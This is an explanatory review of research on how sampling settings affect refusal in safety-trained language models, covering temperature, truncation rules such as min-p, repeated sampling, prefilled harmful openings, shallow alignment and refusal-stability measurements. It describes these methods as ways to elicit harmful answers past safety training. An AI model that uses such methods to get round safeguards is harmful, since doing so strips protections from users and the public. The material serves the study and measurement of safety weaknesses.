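# Sampling Settings and Refusal in Language Models: Whether Unlikely Tokens Bypass Safety Training, and Whether Training on Them Helps

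## How sampling settings change what a model says

Large language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a procedure called decoding uses those probabilities to pick the next token. Chat assistants also go through safety training, a stage after the main training on text (pretraining) that teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Safety training changes the probabilities so that a refusal is very likely, but it leaves some probability on responses that comply. How often one of those responses appears depends partly on decoding.

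Whoever runs a model can adjust its sampling settings. The temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less likely, a truncation rule removes the least likely ones, and a random seed fixes the particular draw. The number of draws is also a setting. According to *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that changing decoding settings alone made openly available models with safety training give harmful answers substantially more often.

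That finding raises two questions. How much do sampling settings weaken refusals if we count only answers that make sense and are harmful? And since the failures start from tokens the model rarely produces, would training the model on such unlikely outputs help?

### From scores to probabilities

The model's raw output at each step is a list of scores, or logits, one for each token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With u for a score and T for the temperature, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of token i as

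pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 these are the probabilities as training left them. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores and a higher one narrows them. For any two tokens, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature T is the ratio at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T. So T = 2 takes the square root of every ratio, and T = 0.5 squares it. All the sums below use that rule.

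The softmax gives every token some probability because an exponential is never zero. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that this includes tokens that would make no sense as a continuation. Training can greatly lower the score of a token that would begin a harmful answer, but its probability never reaches exactly zero either.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of sampling. It is the limit of the formula as T approaches zero, so software usually labels it temperature 0. It should give the same text every time, but small differences in the order of arithmetic on graphics processors may still change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, allows for this variation even at temperature 0.

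Greedy decoding is predictable, but people don't use it everywhere, mostly because the text gets dull and repetitive. In *Decoding Decoded*, Garces Arias, Li and colleagues (2024) had seven open models continue news items, encyclopedia articles and stories under dozens of settings. They scored the 2.2 million continuations for diversity, with repeated phrases lowering the score. Temperature 0.1 scored about 11 out of 100, while temperature 1.0 scored 93, the same as human writing. These were open-ended continuations, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a chat assistant's answers, but it explains why people who want varied text raise the temperature.

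### One complying token, then fifty thousand

Developers train a model to imitate example responses that refuse harmful requests, then use reinforcement learning to reward responses that people prefer (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*). Both steps raise the scores of tokens that begin a refusal, such as the "I" in "I cannot", well above those of tokens that would begin a compliant answer.

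Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens and, at a temperature of T = 1, a harmful request gave the refusing token a probability of 99.9% and the complying token 0.1%, a ratio of 999 to 1. At T = 2, the ratio shrinks to its square root, about 31.6 to 1, and the complying token rises to about 3.1%, making it about thirty times as likely. At T = 0.5, the ratio is squared to roughly 998,000 to 1, and the complying token falls to about one in a million, a thousandth of its original probability.

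A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and nearly all of them are neither a refusal nor the start of a useful answer, so making a refusal less likely with a high temperature does not necessarily make a useful answer likely. If the same 0.1% is spread equally over 50,000 unlikely tokens, each has a probability of two in a hundred million. At T = 2, each one's probability relative to the refusing token rises to the square root of its former value, or about 0.00014, and together the 50,000 tokens hold about 88% of the probability.

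| Temperature | One complying token | 50,000 unlikely tokens together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 in a million | about 2 in 100 billion |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 1.0% | 27% |
| 2.0 | 3.1% | 88% |

At T = 2, in the right-hand column, the model produces a random token, then most likely another, and the text turns to nonsense within a few words instead of becoming a harmful answer. The exact percentages are only an illustration because no real tail is this even, but real models do have long tails of unlikely tokens. Holtzman and colleagues blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of low-probability tokens for the incoherent text they got from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, without raising the temperature. They also saw the damage build up, as a few odd tokens made an odd context from which the model had trouble getting back to ordinary prose.

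When a higher temperature makes refusal less likely in an unprotected model, most of the lost probability goes to junk tokens, not to compliance as the two-token example suggests.

### What truncation does

With truncation, the software removes the least likely tokens, rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one, and samples from what is left. Three truncation rules matter here.

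- **Top-k** keeps the k most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities. With k = 1 it is greedy decoding.
- **Top-p**, also called nucleus sampling, sorts the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Holtzman and colleagues introduced it.
- **Min-p** keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top token has 50%, the cutoff is 5%.

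Top-p keeps fewer tokens when the model is more certain, while top-k always keeps the same number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with two examples. After "2 + 2 =", nearly all the probability is on "4", so top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only that token, while top-k with k = 50 also keeps 49 wrong answers. After "I enjoy eating", dozens of foods are plausible, so top-k with k = 5 excludes too many, while top-p keeps more of them. Common values of p are 0.9 to 0.95, and many systems apply top-k and top-p together. Among the models that Howard and colleagues tested, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B defaults to p = 0.8 and k = 20, and Google's Gemma 4 models default to p = 0.95 and k = 64.

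The order in which the software applies temperature and truncation also matters. If it truncates first, top-p at 0.9 keeps only the refusing token in the 50,000-token example, because that token alone has more than 90% of the probability. Changing the temperature afterward has no effect. If the software first applies a temperature of 2, the refusing token's probability falls to about 12%, and top-p must keep about 44,000 junk tokens to reach 90%. Top-k with k = 40 works much better in this case because it keeps only 39 junk tokens, which together have about a 0.5% chance of being sampled. Min-p at 0.1 keeps only the refusing token, because its cutoff is 1.2% and every junk token is far below that.

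The weakness of top-p also shows up in real text. Howard and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with its default truncation, top-p at 0.9 alone. Their detector for degenerate text flagged 70.5% of completions at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2.0. They had to give the model a different truncation rule before they could study its refusals at high temperature. So only some truncation rules prevent nonsense. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), which proposes another rule, likewise reports that in creative-writing comparisons some older methods collapse at high temperature, while min-p and its own rule do not.

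*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) presents min-p, a sampling rule designed for high temperatures. In one example, a sentence about rainbows breaks off at "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of", and the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. At a temperature of 3, "light" falls to 34.4%. Top-p raises it only to 38.2% and keeps words such as "water" and "moisture". Min-p keeps only "light", at 80.9%, and "sunlight", at 19.1%.

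The nonsense has gone. But the second choice, which began at 1.3%, now comes up about one time in five.

A story writer would use the method for this effect, but it becomes a safety problem when "light" is replaced with the opening of a refusal and "sunlight" with the opening of a compliant answer. For example, the refusing token might have a probability of 97.9%, one complying token 2%, and 50,000 junk tokens the remaining 0.1% between them. At T = 2 without truncation, the complying token falls to 1.7% because the junk tokens make up 86% of the total. Applying min-p at 0.1 after the temperature removes the junk tokens and raises the complying token to 12.5%. Neither the higher temperature nor the truncation would have raised it alone. Truncation makes a high temperature usable, so a failed refusal can turn into readable text.

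Whether a given setting exposes a given failure depends on how unlikely the failure was to begin with. When temperature is applied first, min-p with fraction f keeps a token if its probability at T = 1 is at least f^T times the top token's, so it removes fewer unlikely tokens as temperature rises. With f = 0.1, the threshold is 1/10 at T = 1, 1/100 at T = 2 and 1/1000 at T = 3. The complying token in the first example, at 1 to 999, would be cut at T = 2 but narrowly kept at T = 3.

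Nguyen, Baker and colleagues claimed that min-p produces better and more diverse text than rival sampling rules. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) disputes this. In its reanalysis of the original human ratings in the high-diversity setting, only one of twelve comparisons between min-p and its rivals remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, min-p beat plain temperature sampling on text quality at T = 3. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the original team had changed the order of temperature and truncation between its two human studies, which makes the two hard to compare. The objection looks strong against the claim that min-p is better in general, but the T = 3 result makes it weaker against the narrower claim that matters for refusals, that min-p keeps text usable at high temperatures.

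Higher temperatures can make a model less accurate even when its text stays coherent. The min-p paper reports that Mistral 7B, a small open model, answers 35% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly with min-p at T = 0.7, 18% at T = 1.5, 6% at T = 2 and none at T = 3. With top-p, its accuracy is already below 1% at T = 1.5. A model that can no longer solve these problems may still produce readable harmful text, but that text could well be less accurate and so less useful to anyone who wanted it.

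### The chance of at least one failure

Everything so far concerns a single draw. People ask again, though, and a service that answers millions of users draws millions of times. Let p now stand for the per-attempt failure probability, the chance that one sampled response to a given request is harmful. The chance that one attempt goes well is 1 − p, the chance that K independent attempts all go well is (1 − p)^K, and so the chance of at least one failure is

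1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer (p = 1%), then 90 attempts (K = 90) have about a 60% chance of producing at least one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses this example. The chance per attempt stays the same throughout, so the increase comes entirely from the number of attempts.

When K times p is small, the formula gives roughly K times p, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 over 100 attempts gives about a 1% chance of at least one failure. When K times p is larger, multiplying overestimates the chance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That averages one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on any particular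 day is about 63%, because some days have none and others have two or three.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays fixed. It also applies to only one request at a time, which is easy to forget when a test covers many. If a hundred requests each fail 1% of the time, about 60 of them will have failed at least once after 90 attempts each. If one request always fails and the other 99 never do, only one will have failed. The average failure rate is 1% in both cases, so it can't be used on its own to predict how many requests will fail at least once. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues give a similar warning about their illustration, and add that it may not describe an attacker who adjusts the request after each refusal, because the attempts then differ.

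Studies in this field usually give the attack success rate as their main result. This is the share of test requests for which at least one response is judged harmful. It rises with the number of attempts per request, K, because each attempt is another chance to produce a harmful response. An attack success rate reported without K is therefore a poor guide to how often the model fails.

### Heat, repetition and choice

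Papers on this subject often run together three ways of getting an unlikely response. One can change the temperature or truncation rule, draw many samples without changing anything, or choose the unlikely tokens deliberately. A simple sum helps to keep them apart. The probability of a harmful response is

P(harmful) = Σ P(opening) × P(harmful given that opening)

with the sum running over all the ways a response might begin.

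Changing the temperature or the truncation rule changes the probabilities on the right-hand side, and therefore p. As the junk tokens showed, it isn't obvious in advance whether p will go up or down. A new random seed leaves p unchanged and only produces another draw. Larsen ran each request at four temperatures, with five seeds at each, so his pooled results mix the effect of changing p with the effect of drawing repeatedly at the same p. His separate results for each temperature come closer to isolating the effect of the seed.

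Drawing more samples at fixed settings raises K and leaves every term of the sum unchanged. Angell and colleagues did this at temperature 1.0 to find failures too rare to show up in a single test. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a smaller version, with 100 responses for each combination of model, prompt and temperature, and reports failure rates above zero even at conservative settings. Repeated sampling does not require an unusual temperature. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues repeated their requests at 0.8, the documented default of Ollama, a program for running models locally.

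Someone can also choose the opening tokens deliberately and let the model continue from there, which sets P(opening) to 1 even for an opening the model might never have produced. An opening of ten tokens, each with a 1% chance, has a probability of one in 10²⁰, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce it. Qi and colleagues discuss fixed openings and random sampling as separate exploits, but trace both to safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens. A test that fixes the opening measures how the model continues after a bad start, but doesn't estimate how often bad starts happen.

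## Why a refusal can depend on its first few words

Nearly all later papers on this subject start from a comparison that Qi and colleagues made in 2024. They compared two small chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-IT, with their base models, which had only been pretrained. They concluded that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of a response, and they called this shallow alignment. If they are right, sampling one unlikely token at the start can lead to text that safety training hardly affected.

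### Refusals that start the same way

In a test with 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

Stock openings like these might be only a habit of style. To test this, Qi and colleagues gave the base models the same requests, supplied the first words of a refusal (a refusal prefix), and let the models continue the response.

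| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base, harmful | Gemma-7B base, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a prefilled opening, the aligned versions gave harmful answers to 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the requests. Starting a base model's answer with the five words "I apologize, but I cannot" therefore made it nearly as safe as a model that had gone through full safety training. This works because pretraining text contains plenty of refusals, and a refusal naturally follows those words. "I apologize" alone works less well, probably because people also apologize before doing what someone asked.

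Two details of the set-up lower these harmfulness rates. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so a somewhat harmful response could pass as safe. Responses were also sampled at a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.6, so a refusing token with more than 60% of the probability was certain to be drawn. We can therefore learn very little about the model's unlikely responses from a rate of 0% under those settings.

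### Measuring the difference token by token

To find out where in a response the aligned and base models differ, Qi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For the next token it is

D = Σ P_aligned(v) × log( P_aligned(v) / P_base(v) )

with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary. In words, draw a token from the aligned model, work out how many times more likely the aligned model made it than the base model did, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. If the two models agree exactly, the result is zero.

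Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the base model gives the refusing one a probability of 10% and the complying one 90%. If the aligned model gives them 99.9% and 0.1%, the divergence between the two models is about 2.29 (using natural logarithms). If one model instead gives a token 90% and the other gives it 88%, the divergence is about 0.002.

The comparison requires both models to continue the same text, so the team had a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with its safeguards removed write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. They then compared the two models' predictions for each token of each answer. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. A little way into a harmful answer, the chat model predicted the next token much as its base model did.

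In a related test that supports this, the team gave the aligned models the beginning of a harmful answer and let them continue it. The share of harmful outputs rose from near zero to over 50% as the beginning got longer.

KL divergence is an average weighted by the aligned model's own probabilities, so tokens that the model has nearly ruled out barely affect it, even though sampling can still pick them. In the two-token example, cutting the complying token from 0.1% to 0.0001% makes a failure a thousand times rarer but only raises the divergence from 2.29 to 2.30. The curve therefore shows where training changed the bulk of the probability, but not how thoroughly training suppressed the rare openings that sampling might hit.

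### Low probability, intact continuation

Why would changing the first few tokens be enough to pass a safety test? A model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for each token, given those before it. Splitting off the first token of a harmful response h to a request x gives

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Qi and colleagues consider an extreme case in which training sets the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model never produces the harmful response in ordinary use, but it would be certain to write the rest if the first token were already in place.

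As a less extreme example, suppose a base model starts to comply with a request 90% of the time, and 80% of those starts lead to a harmful answer, so it gives a harmful answer 72% of the time. Safety training then lowers the 90% to 0.1% but leaves the 80% unchanged, so the model now gives a harmful answer 0.08% of the time. A tester who sampled one response to each of 330 such requests would most likely see no harmful answers.

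A second model is just as unlikely as the first to start complying, but after such a start it continues to a harmful answer only 1% of the time. In the table, the opening and the continuation are each a choice between two options, with no junk tokens, and the temperature rule applies to both.

| | Shallow model | Deeper model |
|---|---|---|
| Complying opening, T = 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful continuation after that opening, T = 1 | 80% | 1% |
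| Harmful response, T = 1 | 0.08% | 0.001% |
| At least one harmful response in 1,000 attempts, T = 1 | 55% | 1% |
| Harmful response, T = 2 | 2.0% | 0.28% |

The two models begin with a refusal equally often, but they behave differently after an unlikely first token. Ordinary decoding doesn't go back and replace a token, and every later token depends on the ones before it. A one-in-a-thousand first token is therefore usually enough to make the shallow model comply, while the deeper model usually still refuses.

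### Why training would stop there

One reason is what the training examples leave out. As Qi and colleagues point out, people who write example responses don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through, so imitation never covers that situation. Reinforcement learning leaves a similar gap, because the model rarely produces such a beginning for the reward to penalize. (The same team later filled the gap with artificial examples of recovery.)

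Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They argue that a model learns little from most of a refusal. When a model is trained to imitate a text, the push on the score of the correct next token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token at 5% gets a push of 0.95, while one at 95% gets 0.05. A base model may give "I cannot" a low probability after a harmful request, but once those words are there, it can produce much of the rest on its own, as the reverse test showed.

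They prove a precise version of this for an idealized case. If the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, then the gradient of its next-token probabilities at those tokens is at most a constant times √(2ε), so a training step barely changes them. With small enough steps, the same holds throughout training, both for imitation and for a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

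Real models are less certain than that. Lyu and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both the refusals and the harmful answers, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at values they describe as around 0.5. They call this a soft version of their assumption, and argue that 0.5 is high when many wordings would do. But a push of 0.5 is still half the maximum, and refusals can be long (one from Llama-2-7B-Chat ran to 325 tokens), so the later tokens together may well get plenty of training. Perhaps most of that training affects how a refusal is phrased, since whether to refuse is settled by then, but the proof doesn't establish that.

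Because of the same tendency to continue whatever is under way, opening with a refusal may not make a model any safer later in its response. Lyu and colleagues found that a model well into a refusal could still switch to a harmful answer if harmful text interrupted it.

### How much the comparison proves

The KL measurement is correlational. It compares finished models, and the training that separates them also taught tone, layout and how to hold a conversation, any of which could change the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues mention earlier work by Lin and colleagues, which found that the difference between aligned and base models also shrinks as the response goes on in settings not specific to safety.

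Training can give a model a very strong preference for one first token even when that choice barely affects its accuracy. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced Gemma4-31B to start its answers to mathematics problems with different tokens. The base version spread its probability over many first tokens, and it got 70% of answers correct when starting with its top choice and 55% when starting with its twentieth. The instruction-tuned version put nearly all its probability on one first token, yet its accuracy hardly changed when it had to start with another.

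So a peak in the divergence at the first token isn't evidence on its own that the token matters. The tests with forced openings are much better evidence, because changing the opening changed the outcome, in both directions. But these tests intervene on the text, so they can't show what happened during training. In 2024 they covered only two model families, at 7 billion parameters each.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds a comparison with harmless requests. At each step, it counted the tokens that had a higher probability under the base model than under the aligned one. The counts were higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones at every position, so chat style alone doesn't explain the effect. The pattern weakened later in the response, as the KL result would suggest. But most of the tokens with higher probability under the base model were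 formatting and punctuation. The comparison also paired the base version of Llama 3.1 with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from comparing two model generations.

### Newer chat models

Base models have changed since 2024, which makes the original contrast harder to repeat. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, before any instruction training, a Qwen model refused 97.5% of harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B 47.5% and a Ministral model 29.5%. Safety training can add few refusals to a model like that Qwen, so a small gap between its base and aligned versions wouldn't show how deep the safety goes.

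Stock refusals are more distinctive in some models than in others. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) used the probability a model gives to the tokens of standard refusals to detect harmful requests. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, this caught 96% of harmful requests but also flagged 39% of benign ones. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the same problem, while the newer Qwen3-8B refused in a more consistent pattern. Adding signals from inside the network raised accuracy for Mistral from 76% to 91.5%. The opening tokens therefore carry much of the information about whether a request is harmful, but in some models far from all of it.

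Refusal still depended on the first few words of the response in newer models, at least through 2025. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and gpt-oss families, among others. Refusal rates fell from close to 100% on direct requests to below 10% when the response already had a short harmful beginning. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, fell more slowly but still dropped below 25%.

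Their other result complicates the word "shallow". They inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and read the network's internal state there. From that state, a simple linear classifier could tell harmful responses from benign ones with over 99.5% accuracy, even in models that were continuing the harmful text. In well-aligned models, inserting the marker was often enough to bring the refusal back. So the network still carries the information that the text is harmful far beyond the first few tokens, but that information has little effect on the next word under ordinary decoding.

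Some safety training also seems to reach beyond the opening. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the parameters most involved in harmful output and then disabled refusal. The reduction in harmful output persisted in Llama's instruction-tuned model and in versions of OLMo (an open model) that had gone through preference training or reinforcement learning. It disappeared in Mistral's instruction-tuned model and in an OLMo version trained only by imitation. This finding is about the models' internals and doesn't translate directly into positions in a text, but it makes it unlikely that safety training only ever changes a few opening tokens.

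Training examples can also affect how far into a response the model's behavior changes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, trained models on responses that distinguish the safe and unsafe readings of a suspicious-looking request before answering. Across three model families, these models' divergence from their base models on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones remained high beyond the first five tokens, and well above that of the official instruction-tuned versions. A long response in an unusual format would raise the divergence even if it were no safer, so this is better evidence that training changed later parts of the response than that it made them safer.

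### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before the response. Their first token starts that reasoning, and "I cannot" may come hundreds of tokens later.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four open models on 1,946 prompts. They sampled five reasoning traces per prompt and five answers per trace, and scored each answer's compliance from 0 to 1. Scores for the same prompt varied much less once the trace was fixed. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation given a fixed trace was 0.003, so almost all the randomness in compliance came from the reasoning.

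They then looked for the point in the reasoning that determined the outcome, using 32 prompts per model for which different reasoning traces had led to different outcomes. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied. On one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over fifteen continuations each. This is the same shallow pattern, but in the reasoning instead of the response. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose safety training teaches it to reason about written policies, the outcome developed gradually, and no single early sentence seemed to determine it.

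Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, put the decision even earlier. In four open models, they trained a simple classifier on the network's internal state at the first reasoning token. It predicted the eventual refusal or compliance with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on refusals and on compliances, so guessing scores 50%. A classifier that saw only the text of that token did little better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end, before the model had produced anything.

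To test whether further reasoning could still change the outcome, researchers cut reasoning traces off at various points and sampled eight answers from each. They averaged 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals among the eight. This measure is 0 when all the answers agree and would average 0.875 if each answer were a coin toss. The average was already below 0.2 after 20% of the reasoning. When the text swung between refusing and complying, 71% to 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the answer.

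This result is reasonably compatible with Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the reasoning matters, though the two seem to conflict. A classifier that is right 88% of the time leaves a minority of cases uncertain, and the 32 prompts came from that minority. Sampling also matters most for those prompts. If a model refuses a request regardless of its reasoning, sampling again changes nothing, but if some reasoning traces lead to refusal and others don't, another sample may change the outcome. Ri and colleagues caution that they tested only open models of moderate size, and that much larger ones may behave differently.

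Some reasoning models lose the refusal late, just before they answer, rather than in their first few words. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal signal through the internal states of several models with incomplete safety training. The signal stayed strong through the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, which are a fixed marker that closes the reasoning.

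Training can also deliberately move the critical point. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that first assesses a request and then produces a token that records its decision. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision token and faded afterwards. The paper presents this as removing the single weak point at the start of a response, but a divergence curve can't show whether an unlikely draw at the new peak would do less damage.

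## Four models at ordinary temperatures: how often the decision changes

If a refusal depends on a few early tokens, ordinary sampling should sometimes break it. Larsen measured how often this happens in four small open models, in a study first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and Google's Gemma 3 12B. Larsen gave each model 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and *HarmBench* (2024), at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Five seeds at each temperature produced 20 responses per request from each model, or 70,080 in all. Top-p and top-k were off, so the models sampled from their whole vocabulary.

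Another language model, the judge, labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer (one that hedges or adds warnings) or full compliance. For comparisons between the four models, the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

### Scoring stability

The Safety Stability Index (SSI) is the share of a request's responses that carry its most common label. If n_R, n_P and n_C are the numbers of refusals, partial answers and full compliances among N responses, then

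SSI = max(n_R, n_P, n_C) / N

Here is an invented request, with five responses at each temperature:

| Temperature | Refusals | Partial answers | Full compliances | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| All 20 responses | 15 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |

Larsen calls a request unstable if its index over all 20 responses is below 0.8, so this one would count. Larsen admits that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but moving it doesn't change the overall pattern. For Llama, 6.2% of requests fall below 0.7 and 17.6% fall below 0.9.

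The index measures consistency rather than safety, so a model that complied with every harmful request would score a perfect 1. Gemma was the most stable of the four models, with 6.7% of requests unstable compared with 12.0% for Qwen 2.5, but it also had the lowest refusal rate.

### How often the label changed

Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. A single partial answer alongside 19 refusals puts a request in this group, so the figure is much higher than the share of unstable requests.

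Part of the variation comes from comparing different temperatures. When only the seed changed, 5.1% of requests to Llama changed label at temperature 0 and 23.6% did at 1.0. Qwen 3's rate rose less, from 12.0% to 18.4%, mainly because it was already high at temperature 0. The average over the four models rose from 7.8% to 19.4%, while the mean SSI fell from 0.977 to 0.942. Most requests never changed label, and an SSI of 0.942 means that, on average, about 0.3 out of five responses to a request differ from the most common label.

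These percentages also depend on the number of responses sampled per request. Suppose a model refuses a request 95% of the time and complies the other 5%. Five responses will include both a refusal and a compliant answer only about 23% of the time, compared with about 64% for 20 responses. With more seeds, the same models would probably have shown more changes.

Many of the changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. In a separate analysis of Llama, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 24.9% of requests changed label under the three-way scoring. The figure falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as unsafe, and to 11.4% if only full compliance does. More than half of the requests that changed label therefore changed only between a refusal and a partial answer.

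### Less stable, but not more compliant

Decisions became less stable as the temperature rose, but the models did not give more harmful answers on average. Full compliance was lowest at the highest temperature, at 3.0% of responses.

Random sampling can turn an answer into a refusal as well as a refusal into an answer, so decisions can become less stable while the overall compliance rate stays the same. If a model always answers two of ten requests and always refuses the other eight, full compliance is 20% and every request has an SSI of 1. If a higher temperature then gives each request a 20% chance of an answer, full compliance is still 20%, but the expected mix of labels gives every request an SSI of 0.8.

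Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a similar pattern in two older models, the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests at each of 49 decoding settings. The average chance that a single response was harmful stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures. As temperature rose, the chance fell for many requests and rose from almost zero to a small value for others.

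That explains a flat average but not a fall. For full compliance to fall, sampling has to turn more compliances into refusals than the reverse, or add enough hedging to full answers that they count as partial. Either could have happened here. The second would be much less reassuring, because a harmful answer with a warning may be just as useful to the person who asked for it.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, however, reports a modest rise in the average for Gemma 3N E4B, another small Google model, whose failure rate was 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The failures included responses that did not refuse but were not explicitly harmful, so the measure is broader than full compliance. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 therefore seems to have a small effect on the average, and the direction may depend on the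 model and on what counts as a failure.

The average matters less to someone who can ask repeatedly. Larsen found at least one full compliance in 454 of the 3,504 request-model pairs (13%). For those 454, the median expected number of attempts before the first compliance was two, and 69% would produce one within five attempts.

An expected wait of two attempts corresponds to a 50% chance per attempt. So in about half of these cases, the model complied at least half the time, which is too often to be a rare accident of sampling. Very unlikely compliances may also exist, but 20 responses per request would miss most of them.

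Within each model, requests that drew more compliance tended to have lower stability, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. (A rank correlation of −1 would mean that stability always fell as compliance rose.) The study interprets this as evidence that models respond inconsistently to borderline requests. That is plausible, but some of the correlation results from how the stability index is calculated. When a model refuses most of the time, each additional compliant response reduces the share of responses with the most common label.

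### Copyright requests

The instability was concentrated in requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which makes the overall figure harder to interpret.

Copyright requests are difficult to label. A model asked for a song's lyrics might refuse, summarize the song, write something in a similar style, or produce a garbled version of the original. The three-way scale classifies responses as declining, hedging or giving substantive help, and it isn't clear where a garbled song belongs. Two responses that reproduce almost the same lyrics could easily get different labels.

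*HarmBench* had already addressed this problem. For most requests, it used a model to judge whether a response was an attempt at the harmful behavior. For copyright requests, a judge could not easily tell an attempt to copy a work from a new text inspired by it. *HarmBench* therefore compared overlapping chunks of the response with chunks of the protected work, allowing for slight differences, and counted a failure only if the model had reproduced the text.

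By that stricter test, some responses that complied with copyright requests might not count as failures, especially since a small model may not have memorized the work. Even the real failures are weak evidence of how stable a model is when asked for help with a weapon. With fewer copyright requests in the test set, the same models would probably have had a lower rate of label changes.

### Changes at temperature 0

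Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet 5% to 12% of requests changed label at temperature 0. Variation in the models' text and in the judge's labels both contributed.

The text varied because of rounding, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Servers process requests in batches, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change the order of addition.

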